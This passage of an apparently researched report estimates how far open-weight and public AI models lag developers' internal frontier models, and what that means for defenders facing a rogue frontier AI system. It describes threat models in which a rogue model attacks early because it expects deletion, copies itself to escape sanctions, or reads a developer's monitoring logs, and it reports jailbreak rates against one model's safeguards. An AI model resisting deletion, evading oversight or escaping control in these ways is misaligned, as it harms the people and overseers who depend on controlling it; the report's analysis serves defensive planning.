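The internal lead is the time between a model's first use inside its developer and its release. According to Redwood Research's *How useful is the information you get*, OpenAI finished pretraining GPT-4 about seven months before release and kept o1 secret for ten months. Both periods probably include much development work, so staff would have had a finished model for less time. Redwood Research also thought that competition had since pushed companies to release models soon after training and testing them.

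Claude Mythos Preview is a more recent case. A METR chart in Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public* dates Anthropic's internal models by when most employees could use them, and places an early version of Mythos Preview in late February 2026. Selected organisations got the model about six weeks later, on 7 April. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the general public in early June, about three and a half months after employees got the early version of Mythos Preview.

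The true lead was probably longer, because a small team usually has a model before most employees do. A model can also cause harm at that stage, as OpenAI's agents did during a test.

The lead can also be estimated from the scores on the same chart. Brinton calculates that from late February to late September, Anthropic's best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of its best public one. The chart uses AECI, an index related to Epoch AI's. On Epoch AI's index, the public frontier rose from about 159 in April to 174 in November, or a little over two points a month. If a point is worth about the same on both indexes, a 5-point gap is a lead of a little over two months.

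The two estimates suggest an internal lead of two to three and a half months. Both come from one company and compare its internal models with its own public ones. The lead would be shorter if measured against every company's public models. GPT-5.5, for example, came out in April and scored only three points below Mythos Preview on Epoch AI's hacking index.

Outsiders can't easily improve on these figures. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster.

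### Adding the internal lead to the public lag

Suppose a developer first uses a model at time t₀ and releases it at t₁, and an open-weight model matches it at t₂. The open-weight model's full lag is

t₂ − t₀ = (t₁ − t₀) + (t₂ − t₁)

The first term is the internal lead and the second is the public lag, so a two-month internal lead and a four-month public lag make six months. Both terms must refer to the same level of ability. If an open-weight model has just caught up with a public model from April, the sum should use the April model's internal lead, which may differ from the newest model's.

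The next table adds the low and high estimates of the internal lead to the public lags from earlier sections.

| Defender's model | Public lag (months) | With a 2-month internal lead | With a 3.5-month internal lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rival company's flagship, level with the public frontier | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| Open-weight model, tasks like those in public tests | 4–6 | 6–8 | 7.5–9.5 |
| Open-weight model, hacking | 6–7 | 8–9 | 9.5–10.5 |
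| Open-weight model, unfamiliar tasks | 8–10 | 10–12 | 11.5–13.5 |

The correction makes the most difference for the rival flagship, which showed almost no capability gap against the public frontier but is some months behind the kind of model that attacked Hugging Face.

The gap in ability adds up in the same way. Epoch AI put the average open-weight gap at 8 points in early 2026. Adding 5 points for the internal lead would bring it to 13, more than half the difference between the original GPT-4 and GPT-5.

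A lead of a given length is also worth more when progress is faster. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, so a two-month lead would equal about four months of progress at the old pace. The estimate is uncertain. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if other companies' models are included. Across that range, a two-month lead would equal between just over two and nearly six months of progress at the old pace.

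### Releases that may never come

All of these estimates assume that the developer eventually releases the model, but that may not happen. In *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), more than two dozen people familiar with the debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI said both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones and were struggling to make them safe enough to release. Some employees wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies for good, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

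If a company holds back a finished model while its staff keep using it, its lead over outside defenders grows by a day each day. Delaying training instead, as Anthropic told Mills it had done with a recent model, avoids this because the stronger model doesn't exist yet.

In *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, Patel (2026) expects the lead of internal models over public ones to grow even without a safety crisis. A public release takes work that internal use does not, such as building misuse filters, user interfaces and secure deployments with cloud partners. A company racing to automate its own research would gain little from that work, and might fear the political reaction to each new release. Patel proposes that no company may use a model to build its successor until the public has had access to it for at least 90 days.

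The rule would give outside defenders three months to study a model before it took part in the most sensitive work in its developer's data centre. It wouldn't remove the internal lead, because the successor could go rogue during testing, before anyone outside had seen it. The rule would also give human attackers the model sooner. Patel replies that if a company's monitors can't catch a user building a bioweapon, the company can't trust them to catch a group of rogue agents either. An Anthropic spokesperson partly agreed, telling Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

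Internal models may also run with fewer restrictions than public ones. AI researchers Alan Chan and Sam Manning told Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, that companies had often not deployed safeguards internally. Defenders could therefore have to plan for an attack by a model that is both newer and less restricted than the public ones.

### What unreleased models have already found

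On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses are in the underlying mathematics and, according to the companies, pose no immediate threat to the public. Both companies are withholding the methods and the exact dates of discovery, so outsiders cannot work out how long the companies knew something that other defenders did not.

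This is a harder problem than a missed bug. A rogue copy of one of those models might be able to find the weaknesses again, but a defender with a weaker model probably couldn't, and can't look them up. Two companies found such weaknesses separately, which suggests that a third could too.

Defenders can protect themselves without understanding the weaknesses. The findings don't affect the post-quantum standards, a newer set of algorithms, based on different mathematics, from the US standards agency NIST. Any organisation can switch to them without a frontier model, although the switch takes time. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their systems in the first half of 2027, and critical systems earlier.

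Anthropic had shared earlier findings more openly. In July, its *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that researchers found with Mythos Preview, which most defenders still couldn't use. One significantly weakened HAWK, a digital signature scheme designed to withstand quantum computers. The other worked on a shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Neither attack affected any system in use, so Anthropic could publish both, and engineers without access to the model could take the results into account. Publishing a finding gives outsiders some of the benefit of a restricted model, but the more dangerous the finding, the less a company can safely publish.

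### When the best model was never an option

The capability cost of a defender's choice of model depends on the best model that defender could have used instead. This is separate from the defender's distance to the attacker, which depends on the best model anyone has.

Suppose a rogue internal model is rated 100 Elo points above the best model a hospital can use, which is rated 100 points above an open-weight model. By the contest formula, a defender equal to the attacker would catch 50% of attacks, the hospital's best available model 36%, and the open-weight model 24%. The open-weight model would therefore miss 26 more attacks in every hundred than an equal defender. Only 12 of those misses would result from choosing the open-weight model, because the hospital would miss the other 14 even with its best available model.

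Because the loss of capability is smaller, replacing the stronger model also makes sense at a lower chance of a disabling shared flaw. The threshold is 33% when measured from the model the hospital can actually use, compared with 52% when measured from an equal defender. The open-weight model still lets through 76% of attacks, so the hospital is badly protected, but that is mostly a reason to add other defences.

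This reasoning doesn't apply to the developer, which can use its internal model as a monitor and loses the full difference in capability if it uses a weaker one. Containment matters most at the developer because a rogue system may well start there.

### Limits from companies and governments

For other defenders, access to frontier models depends on the task. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it was worried that the model would make large-scale attacks more likely, according to Fortune (2026), and gave it only to selected organisations. Fable 5, the strongest public model, was open to everyone, but its safeguards passed some security requests to a weaker model, so defenders who paid for Fable 5 could still get the weaker model's answer.

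Later versions allowed more. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes one model with two levels of safeguards. Fable 5.1 lets any user search source code for vulnerabilities but blocks riskier requests that could help attackers as well as defenders. Anthropic accepts that its filters will also block some harmless work. Mythos 5.1 has looser limits and is available only to vetted users.

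An ordinary company therefore loses some capability if it searches its code with an open-weight model, because it could have used Fable. It loses much less when it needs help with malicious code, because hosted models may refuse, as they did for Hugging Face. The tests in earlier sections don't reflect this difference. CAISI, for instance, tested the closed models without their outer filters, so its results overstate what an unvetted defender would lose by using an open-weight model for tasks those filters block.

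Filters can make a stronger model catch fewer attacks than a weaker one. Suppose a hosted model catches 90% of attacks when it answers, but its filters block 30% of the defender's requests. It then catches 63% overall, less than an open-weight model that catches 70%. The two models catch the same share when the filters block about 22% of requests. If the defender sends only the blocked requests to the open-weight model, and those are no harder than the rest, the pair catches 84%. A blocked request is easier to plan for than a shared flaw, because the defender can usually see the block. The defender would lose that advantage if the provider passed requests to a weaker model without notice.

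According to Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, the Trump administration required companies to limit their models' cybersecurity abilities before releasing them. In June 2026 it also used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which didn't return until 1 July. For nearly three weeks, a defender who had built a monitor on either model needed a substitute, even if it was less capable. The order also widened the gap between Anthropic's public and internal models. Counting the withdrawal, Brinton found an average gap of 5.4 points.

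Like the removal of Kimi's hacking skills, these limits hold back defenders but not a rogue internal model. One security researcher told Axios (*China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*) that he uses frontier models to see how abilities such as persuasion and bug-finding are changing. He worried that restrictions would leave defenders with fewer ways to anticipate attacks.

### Access for vetted defenders

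Anthropic and OpenAI run programmes that lift some of the limits for defenders they trust.

| Programme | Who qualifies | What they receive | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project Glasswing (Anthropic) | organisations that maintain critical software and meet Anthropic's security requirements | Claude Mythos Preview | about 50 in April 2026, and about 150 more from June |
| Claude Security (Anthropic) | any Claude Enterprise customer | code scanning and suggested patches, powered by Mythos 5.1 since September | open to all such customers |
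| Trusted Access for Cyber (OpenAI) | individuals who verify their identity, and teams that defend critical software | GPT-5.4-Cyber, which refuses less security work | expanding to thousands of people and hundreds of teams |
| Daybreak Cyber Partner Program (OpenAI) | approved security companies and consultancies | OpenAI's frontier cyber models, for use in services to customers | 16 partners named in August 2026 |

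Glasswing is the hardest programme to join. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that a major attack on most of the new partners could affect more than 100 million people. The new partners come from more than 15 countries and include power, water and healthcare organisations. Anthropic also expected that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would need the most advanced tools. The roughly 200 organisations in Glasswing are at most about 0.1% of that number. Anthropic planned to reach many more through a Cyber Verification Program, which would grant Mythos-class abilities for specific defensive tasks.

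OpenAI's programme for individuals is easier to join. It began in February 2026 with automated identity checks, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*. GPT-5.4-Cyber can analyse compiled software for malware or flaws without the source code, which helps a defender who finds an unknown program on a machine. OpenAI also committed $10 million in credits for security teams. Members still may not create malware or test systems without authorisation.

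A defender can benefit from Daybreak without joining a program, because partners build its models into their own products and services. OpenAI's *Putting frontier cyber models in more trusted hands* (2026) names partners such as Accenture, Cisco and CrowdStrike. They can use Daybreak Blue for general defensive work and Daybreak Red for more closely controlled work, such as simulated attacks. Their customers don't get access to the models, so they receive the findings but can't test the model themselves.

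These programmes spare members much of the capability loss that refusals cause. They can also shorten the internal lead. Glasswing's first partners got Mythos Preview about six weeks after most Anthropic staff did, while the public waited about 15 weeks for a similar model. Similarly, OpenAI said in September that it would at first limit Astra's most powerful hacking abilities to trusted testers, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). However, no member gets every internal model, and a defender who applies only after an intrusion begins may have to wait for approval while the attacker is still inside.

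### Back on the same few models

Trusted access to Mythos also gives a company less reason to keep an open-weight model. If most of the important defenders choose Mythos over a mix of models, they will all be exposed to its flaws. Anthropic chose the Glasswing partners because many people depend on their software, so a failure common to all of them would be unusually serious.

Buying from several security companies may not keep a customer from relying on a single model. Cisco and CrowdStrike belong to both Glasswing and Daybreak, so they can compare the two developers' models, but their customers may not know which model produced a given alert. A bank that buys from two vendors could believe it has two independent monitors when both run on the same OpenAI model. It should ask each vendor which model it uses and what would replace that model in an emergency.

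The developer also stays in control of access. Daybreak's safeguards can include logging and monitoring what partners do. This is sensible against misuse but risky if the rogue system is inside OpenAI, because that system might be able to read the logs and learn what the defenders had found. OpenAI might also have to shut the model down to contain the problem when its partners most needed it.

Joining both companies' programmes would protect a defender against losing access to one of them, but not against a flaw that both companies' models share or a government order that covers both. For those cases, the defender needs a model it can run without either company. Some large vendors have begun to work on this. After the Hugging Face attack, Nvidia launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations, including Microsoft, CrowdStrike and Hugging Face, to share open security tools. Platformer regards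 it mostly as a lobbying effort.

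## Whether the gap is shrinking

A defender who vets an open-weight model today will probably rely on it or its successors for years. The value of that backup depends on whether its lag behind the frontier shrinks or grows. The lag in general capability has risen and fallen since 2023, with no clear trend since early 2025. The lag in hacking ability has probably shrunk since 2025. But frontier models now improve faster, so a lag of the same length can mean a larger capability gap.

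### The general lag since 2023

Open-weight developers spent 2023 and the first half of 2024 trying to match GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. According to scores Epoch AI published in September 2026, none succeeded until Meta released Llama 3.1-405B on 23 July 2024. That release cut the gap between the best open-weight and closed models from more than 16 months to 33 days, because Llama 3.1-405B scored just below Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best closed model at the time.

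The lag suddenly fell by 15 months, but the capability gap shrank by only about four points, from about five to one. The frontier had gained four points since GPT-4, so a small improvement was enough to pass more than a year of closed-model releases.

The table shows the lag for some of the leading open-weight models since then, using the same set of scores.

| Open-weight model | Released | ECI | First closed model at that level | Lag on release (months) | Points behind the best closed model |
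|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1-405B | July 2024 | 129.0 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.1 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | o1-mini | 3.4 | 10 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1 | 1.1 | 3 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | 146.1 | o3 | 6.7 | 4 |
| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | GPT-5 | 5.7 | 7 |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | 152.0 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6.9 | 10 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 4.4 | 5 |

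Cloutier and colleagues explain the gap's widening and narrowing as cycles. A leading company finds a new approach, such as training models to reason at length, and pulls ahead. Other developers then work out what it did and catch up. OpenAI's first reasoning models opened a gap in September 2024, and DeepSeek-R1 closed most of it four months later.

Cloutier and colleagues also argue that each catch-up cycle is about half as long as the one before. Open-weight models took well over a year to match the first closed model of the early period, 8.5 months in the reasoning period, and 4.8 months in the current period of AI agents. But this trend rests on only three periods, and the 4.8-month figure depends on starting with Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-5.2 scored higher on the same tests, and open-weight models took six months to match it, about 70% of 8.5 months rather than half. The measure also tracks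 how long open-weight models take to match the first model of each period, and by then the frontier has usually moved on.

### Which changes are larger than the error

A small error in a model's score can cause a large error in its estimated lag. Epoch AI's 90% interval for Kimi K3's score is 154.7 to 159.7, which puts the model between 7.1 and 2.8 months behind the frontier at release. The same calculation for GLM-5.2 gives 6.1 to 8.3 months. These ranges overlap, so the drop from 6.9 months for GLM-5.2 to 4.4 for Kimi K3 could be noise. For Llama 3.1-405B, the range is zero to 16 months.

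The choice of index matters just as much. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that DeepSeek-V3 was 9.8 months behind on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, level with Claude 3 Opus. On Epoch AI's scores, the same model was 3.4 months behind. The lag on the Artificial Analysis index fell from that peak to between 2 and 3.5 months by June 2026. The index's early figures are the least reliable because it uses today's hard tests, which are poor at ranking older, weaker models.

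The indexes differ on whether the gap has grown or shrunk since January 2025. On Epoch AI's scores, the lag rose from about one month for DeepSeek-R1 to more than six for GLM-5.2, a change larger than the error in either model's score. The lag also rose after DeepSeek-R1 on individual benchmarks, both public and private. But on the index that Raschka uses, it fell from 130 days for DeepSeek-R1 at release to 95 for Kimi K3 and 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro.

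Averages over longer periods are steadier and show almost no change. Epoch AI estimated the lag at 3.5 months for the period from 2023 through October 2025, and at four months for early 2026. The earlier figure has a wide margin of error and comes from a different procedure, so the difference is weak evidence that the lag grew. In February, Lambert (2026) judged in *Open models in perpetual catch-up* that the lag was holding steady at about six months, even though every four to six months a new release prompts talk of open models catching up. After Kimi K3 came out, the estimate in his newsletter, Interconnects, fell to perhaps three to five months.

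### The lag in hacking ability

There is better evidence that the lag in hacking ability has shrunk. AISI found that open-weight models released between January and September 2025 trailed the frontier by six to ten months. In July 2026, the two open-weight models it tested trailed by four and five months on narrow tasks. Both lags are below the 2025 range, so the change is probably real, although two models are a small sample and the 2025 figures come from unpublished internal tests. On AISI's simulated networks, GLM-5.2 was almost seven months behind, which is within the 2025 range.

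Other estimates from 2026 are similar. The Decoder reports that Lyptus Research tested models on 291 hacking tasks and found a lag of about 5.7 months. Barry found a lag of six to seven months in October, which corresponds to four to five months at GLM-5.3's release.

Chinese developers' priorities may explain some of the progress. Axios reports that they have been tuning their open-weight models for security work while some American companies slow down releases. In Z.ai's own tests, GLM-5.3 solved 84.5% of CyberGym, more than Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. GLM-5.3 therefore showed no lag on that benchmark in August, but CyberGym is public and mostly tests whether a model can find known flaws. Epoch AI's index, which covers more kinds of hacking, still put GLM-5.3 months behind.

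AISI cautioned that it couldn't predict from its July result whether open-weight models would repeat the large jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. By mid-October they hadn't done so on Epoch AI's hacking index, where the best open-weight model was still five points below Mythos Preview. Analysts can record how long a lead lasted only after it ends, so the longest leads appear in the data last.

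### The forecast for 3 December 2026

In June 2026, Jamie Dborin, a founder of the AI company Doubleword, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index in *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026* (Dborin, 2026). The lag had been shrinking since summer 2024, and the line would reach zero around 3 December 2026. Dborin wasn't entirely serious about the prediction, and tested it by repeating the analysis on 18 benchmarks. The average lag across them was almost flat, at just under five months for the whole period.

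When the predicted date came, Raschka found that the best open-weight model was 93 days behind on a related index from the same firm. In June, yaroslavvb had put GLM-5.2 at 3.4 months behind on the index that Dborin used. The two indexes aren't identical, but the lag seems to have hardly changed in the six months when it should have disappeared.

The line failed for two reasons that apply to many such forecasts. First, it started near the peak around DeepSeek-V3, when the lag was almost ten months, and a line that starts near an unusually high value tends to slope down. Second, much of the improvement came from coding. The lag on the coding index fell from 15 months to one or two, while on most other benchmarks it grew moderately. Defenders who want a model to write patches may have benefited, but those who want one to investigate intrusions can't assume they did.

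The average over 18 benchmarks was the better guide, but it could also hide a change that matters to a defender, because a fast improvement in coding and slow declines in other areas can cancel out.

### Why a steady lag can mean a growing gap

A lag measures time, but a defender needs to know how much less the weaker model can do. One way to compare models is by task length, meaning how long a skilled person would need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. METR has found that this length grows exponentially. If it doubles every D months at the frontier, then at time t it is

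T(t) = T₀ × 2^(t/D)

An open-weight model with a lag of L months can do today what the frontier could do at t − L. Dividing the frontier's current task length by its length L months ago gives

task length ratio = 2^(L/D)

Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* uses METR's data to compare the length of tasks that open-weight and closed models can handle. With open-weight models about 4.4 months behind and task length for closed models doubling every 5.5 months, the best closed model can handle tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or 1.74, times as long as the best open-weight model can. If the closed model can handle 12-hour tasks, the open-weight model can handle tasks of about seven hours.

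Lyptus Research found that the length of hacking tasks AI models can handle doubles every 5.7 months. It estimated that non-frontier models lag the frontier by the same amount of time, so frontier models could handle attacks about twice as long. The token budget made a bigger difference. Giving GPT-5.3-Codex ten million tokens instead of two million raised its task length from 3.1 hours to 10.5. A defender with a weaker model could close some of the gap with a larger token budget, if that model gains as much from it.

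The ratio stays the same if the lag and the doubling time do. If frontier progress speeds up while the lag stays at 4.4 months, the ratio rises. The table uses METR's November 2026 estimate that Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks had about doubled in speed, along with lower and higher figures from other ways of analysing the evidence.

| Speed-up at the frontier | Doubling time (months) | Task length ratio with a 4.4-month lag |
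|---|---|---|
| none | 5.5 | 1.7 |
| 1.1 times | 5.0 | 1.8 |
| 1.4 times | 3.9 | 2.2 |
| 2 times | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 2.9 times | 1.9 | 5.0 |

At double the pace, the open-weight model in the earlier example could handle only four-hour tasks when the frontier could handle 12-hour tasks. The ratios in the lower rows may be too high, because Mozilla's doubling time comes from data that could already include part of the speed-up.

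Google DeepMind, by contrast, reported in October 2026 no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI was writing most of its production code. Both reports could be right, since the companies may differ in how they use AI in research and how they measure progress. The fastest company matters most to a defender facing a rogue system, because the most capable attacker is likely to come from that company.

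If only one company speeds up, its rivals will also fall behind. So far a rival's flagship has been the substitute that gives up the least capability, but that could change. Older frontier models would fall even further behind. A defender who keeps a nine-month-old model because of its track record accepts a ratio of 3.1 at the old pace and 9.7 at the doubled pace.

Epoch AI's general index also shows faster progress. The frontier gained about six points a year among models without extended reasoning and has gained about 14 a year since the first reasoning models in September 2024. A six-month lag therefore meant a gap of about three points at the old rate and means about seven now. Claude Fable 5.2's score of 174 in November was at the top of the range that Epoch AI's trend predicted for that date. Progress may be accelerating further, but this is only one model, and Epoch AI had recalculated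 the index since fitting the trend.

A steady lag is less of a problem for jobs that don't get harder. If sorting a familiar kind of alert takes the same skill next year, an open-weight model that can't do it now may be able to within months. The ratio of frontier to open-weight capability matters when defenders are competing against attackers, because a stronger attacker can plan longer operations and hide them better.

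### What drives the lag

Closed companies have gained less from their greater computing power than might be expected. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about 11 times as much computing to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5, although the figure for GPT-5 is speculative. Yet Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 less than six months later. Lambert suggests that returns to computing may diminish, so that each further gain requires multiplying the computing used. Developers who follow others also waste less on ideas that don't work.

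A lack of money may come to limit Chinese open-weight developers more than a lack of skill. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicted that they could have trouble raising funds as early as the end of 2026, and that the effect on their models would appear three to nine months later. If so, the lag would start to grow during 2027.

Distillation, or training a model on other models' outputs, helps developers who are behind catch up quickly. In February, Lambert thought that it probably explained much of how open-weight models kept up, but that it mattered less as developers shifted to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by attempting tasks and being scored. Interconnects likewise expresses doubt that regulating distillation would determine how far behind open-weight models are.

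Efforts to stop open-weight developers from training on frontier models' answers would probably lengthen the lag somewhat, but not indefinitely. The strongest protection is to keep a model private, since outsiders can't collect answers from a model they can't use. If frontier developers increasingly keep their best models private, open-weight developers will have only weaker ones to learn from.

Closed companies can also train their models on the failures they see when people use tools such as Claude Code for real jobs. According to Interconnects, this is the first clear technical area where closed companies could widen their lead. The advantage would appear mainly on unfamiliar work, where open-weight models already trail the most.

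AI-assisted research could widen the gap fastest, because the company with the best internal model gets the most help. Open-weight developers can use public models for their own research, so they should also speed up, but later and probably by less. Nobody has published an estimate of their speed-up comparable to METR's estimate for Anthropic.

**Delays in publishing weights** have so far added only weeks to the gap. Abdullahi reports in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai held back the model's weights for two weeks to finish its safety work. Selected security partners could use GLM-5.3 during the delay. Kimi K3's weights also came out after its launch. If developers began to hold back their most capable models for months, defenders without partner access would have to wait that long to use them.

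A ban on open-weight models is a larger risk for defenders than for attackers, because a law-abiding American company would have to comply, while a rogue system would be unaffected. Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban in summer 2026 and decided against it. Interconnects argues that a ban wouldn't work, because training a model near the frontier costs little compared with running it for many users, and some other country would eventually train and release one. If a ban covered only Chinese models, a company that complied would lag nearly twice as far behind the frontier, by Raschka's figures.

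Pauses at leading companies reduce the lag only if they slow training. If every leading company stopped training for six weeks while open-weight developers continued, open-weight models could catch up by at most six weeks, and by less if the companies kept improving their methods during the pause. Anthropic has delayed training a recent model, but one company's delay has little effect if its rivals continue.

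A pause in releases makes the public lag look shorter, but it doesn't make defenders any safer from models that labs keep internal. Cloutier and colleagues considered whether long safety tests explain why open-weight models seem to be catching up faster. They doubt it, because long waits between training and release aren't new. GPT-4 was released 218 days after it finished training, while Fable 5 was released about 114 days after the assumed end of training for Mythos.

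### Three scenarios for the end of 2027

How the lag changes depends on how fast open-weight developers improve compared with the leaders. If both improve steadily, and open-weight developers improve at a fraction f of the leaders' pace, the lag changes by 1 − f months each month. It stays the same if their paces are equal, and grows by about 3.6 months a year if open-weight developers improve at 70% of the leaders' pace.

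The table starts from a lag of 4.4 months at the end of 2026. It shows the gap a year later if the frontier advances at its recent pace (14 ECI points a year and a doubling time of 5.5 months) and if it advances at twice that pace.

| Scenario | Lag at the end of 2027 | Gap at the recent pace | Gap at twice the pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lag shrinks | 2 months | 2 points; tasks 1.3 times as long | 5 points; tasks 1.7 times as long |
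| Lag holds | 4.4 months | 5 points; tasks 1.7 times as long | 10 points; tasks 3.0 times as long |
| Lag grows | 8 months | 9 points; tasks 2.7 times as long | 19 points; tasks 7.5 times as long |

For the lag to shrink to two months, open-weight developers would need to improve about 20% faster than the leaders for a year. Mozilla found a larger difference than that, with task length doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both trends continued from the end of 2026, open-weight models would catch up in about 11 months, around November 2027. But this is the same kind of forecast as the one for 3 December, and it assumes that the developers of closed models don't speed up.

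A steady lag fits the long-run averages best, but it wouldn't necessarily mean a steady capability gap. At double the pace of progress, the gap would be about ten points, as large as it was when GLM-5.2 came out and slightly larger than the average in early 2026.

The lag could grow even if open-weight developers don't slow down. If the leaders doubled their pace at the start of 2027 and open-weight developers kept improving at the old pace, the lag would be about 8.2 months by the end of the year. Frontier models could then handle tasks almost eight times as long as open-weight models could. Open-weight models would still be far better than today's, but they would be much poorer substitutes for the best model available.

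Recent evidence suggests that the lag will stay between three and seven months while the capability gap widens, because there is more evidence that the leaders have sped up than that open-weight developers have sped up as much. An early test is how long open-weight models take to match Claude Fable 5.2. A match in January 2027 would mean a lag of two months, and a match in late March would mean 4.4 months. If no open-weight model has matched it by July, the lag will have reached eight months.

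## Whether a weaker defence can hold against a stronger rogue system

If open-weight models stay three to seven months behind the frontier, a defender who relies on them will be weaker than a rogue frontier system. The defender would lose most contests of skill alone, but few attacks depend only on skill. Defenders usually have more computers and people than the attacker, can prepare in advance, and can switch off machines the attacker needs. Researchers disagree about how much these advantages help, and events in 2026 have tested some of their arguments.

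### More computers, people and authority

*The strategy-stealing assumption* (Christiano, 2019) considers whether people could keep their influence over the future in competition with AI systems that have other goals. The assumption is that whatever such a system might do to gain influence, people could do something similar with more money and computers, because they start out with nearly all of the world's resources. The idea comes from game theory. In noughts and crosses, the second player can't have a strategy that always wins, because the first player could make any move and then use the same strategy.

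The argument assumes that people have AI systems that know as much about useful strategies as their opponents do. A defender with a weaker model has no such system, and can't copy a strategy that neither its staff nor its model understands. Copying takes time. Defenders can't respond if a rogue system can win with its first move or if nobody knows it exists. The argument also assumes that both sides have the same amount to lose. If a disaster that ruins both would hurt people more than the AI, the AI can threaten to cause one.

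Extra resources can partly make up for a worse model. A defender can run more monitors and test its own systems more often, and repeated attempts help with any task the model can do at all. But this advantage in numbers may not last. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that even AI systems with human-level ability could come to outnumber people and control more resources than they do.

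The first rogue systems might also attack too early. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* points out that a model that expects its developer to delete it may prefer a small chance of success to certain defeat. It might also overestimate its chances, or want something much smaller than control of the world. A weaker defence could survive such an attack, and the defenders would learn from it.

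Legal authority is a less reliable advantage. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) argues that sanctions, legal liability and even military force may stop working once an AI system can copy itself and secure its own computing power and energy. Until then, a government can order a hosting company to switch off the machines running the system. Authority is therefore most useful early in an attack, which supports the paper's advice to prepare dedicated teams and resources beforehand. The paper also warns that developers train AI models on public discussions of how to detect and counter malicious AI. This gives defenders a reason not to publish which models they use as monitors.

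### Which side the lag helps

The policy researcher Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, argues that governments can't indefinitely keep a dangerous ability from spreading, because the cost of matching any given model falls quickly. A task that needs a world-class computing cluster today may run on a gaming chip in a couple of years. She calls the time before then an adaptation buffer, when defenders know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare. For instance, power and water companies could rework their security, and developers could build the newest AI abilities into widely used defensive software.

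Defenders had such a buffer in 2026, when nearly five months passed between Anthropic's announcement of Mythos Preview in April and the release of GLM-5.3's weights. That release gave anyone a model that could also build exploits from start to finish. Fasano and colleagues found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests, so the safeguards would not have kept criminals from using the model.

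Some defenders used the time well. A single Firefox release fixed 271 vulnerabilities found with an early version of Mythos Preview, and Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, wrote that "defenders finally have a chance to win, decisively" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*, agreed, assuming that defenders can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many projects couldn't do so, and well after GLM-5.3 came out, outside maintainers still had a large backlog of flaws that Anthropic had reported to them.

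Toner says outright that her argument covers misuse by people and not takeover by AI. The same lag that protects defenders in the first case leaves them exposed in the second. Let L be the lag and d the time needed to deploy a fix, and suppose that defenders find a flaw as soon as their model can. If the defenders have frontier models and the attackers have trailing ones, the attackers can use the flaw for

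max(0, d − L)

If the lag is five months and a fix takes two months to deploy, the defenders could take three months to notice the flaw and still close it in time to avoid any exposure.

Now suppose that the attacker is a rogue frontier system and the defenders have the trailing model. The system can find the flaw five months before the defenders can, and they then need another two months to deploy the fix. The exposure is up to

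L + d

or seven months. It could be shorter, because the rogue system may not look for the flaw at once, and a person or an ordinary scanning tool may find it first.

| Lag (months) | Time to deploy a fix (months) | Frontier defenders, trailing attackers: exposure (months) | Trailing defenders, rogue frontier system: exposure (months) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 2 | 0 | 7 |
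| 5 | 0.25 | 0 | 5.25 |
| 5 | 8 | 3 | 13 |

Policies that delay open-weight models therefore reduce one risk and increase the other. Each month of delay extends the lead of defenders with frontier models over criminals by a month, but it also puts anyone who has to fight a rogue frontier system with an open-weight model another month behind. If the rogue system is an internal model two months ahead of public ones, the seven-month gap grows to nine.

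A defender with a weak model can avoid most of this exposure if someone else finds the flaw. Suppose a rival company's trustworthy frontier model finds the flaw at the same time as the rogue system and helps produce a fix. For networks that install the fix, the exposure then falls to the two months of deployment, however weak their monitors are. But such help may not reach everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that the benefits of defensive AI go to those who can access, afford and operate the most capable systems, and that this applies to countries as well as to organisations with old systems and small budgets.

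### When a fix reveals the flaw

The calculation for trailing attackers assumes that they learn of a flaw only when their own model can find it. But a published fix can show them the flaw's location much sooner. Security researchers use the term "patch gap" for the time between a fix becoming public and reaching users.

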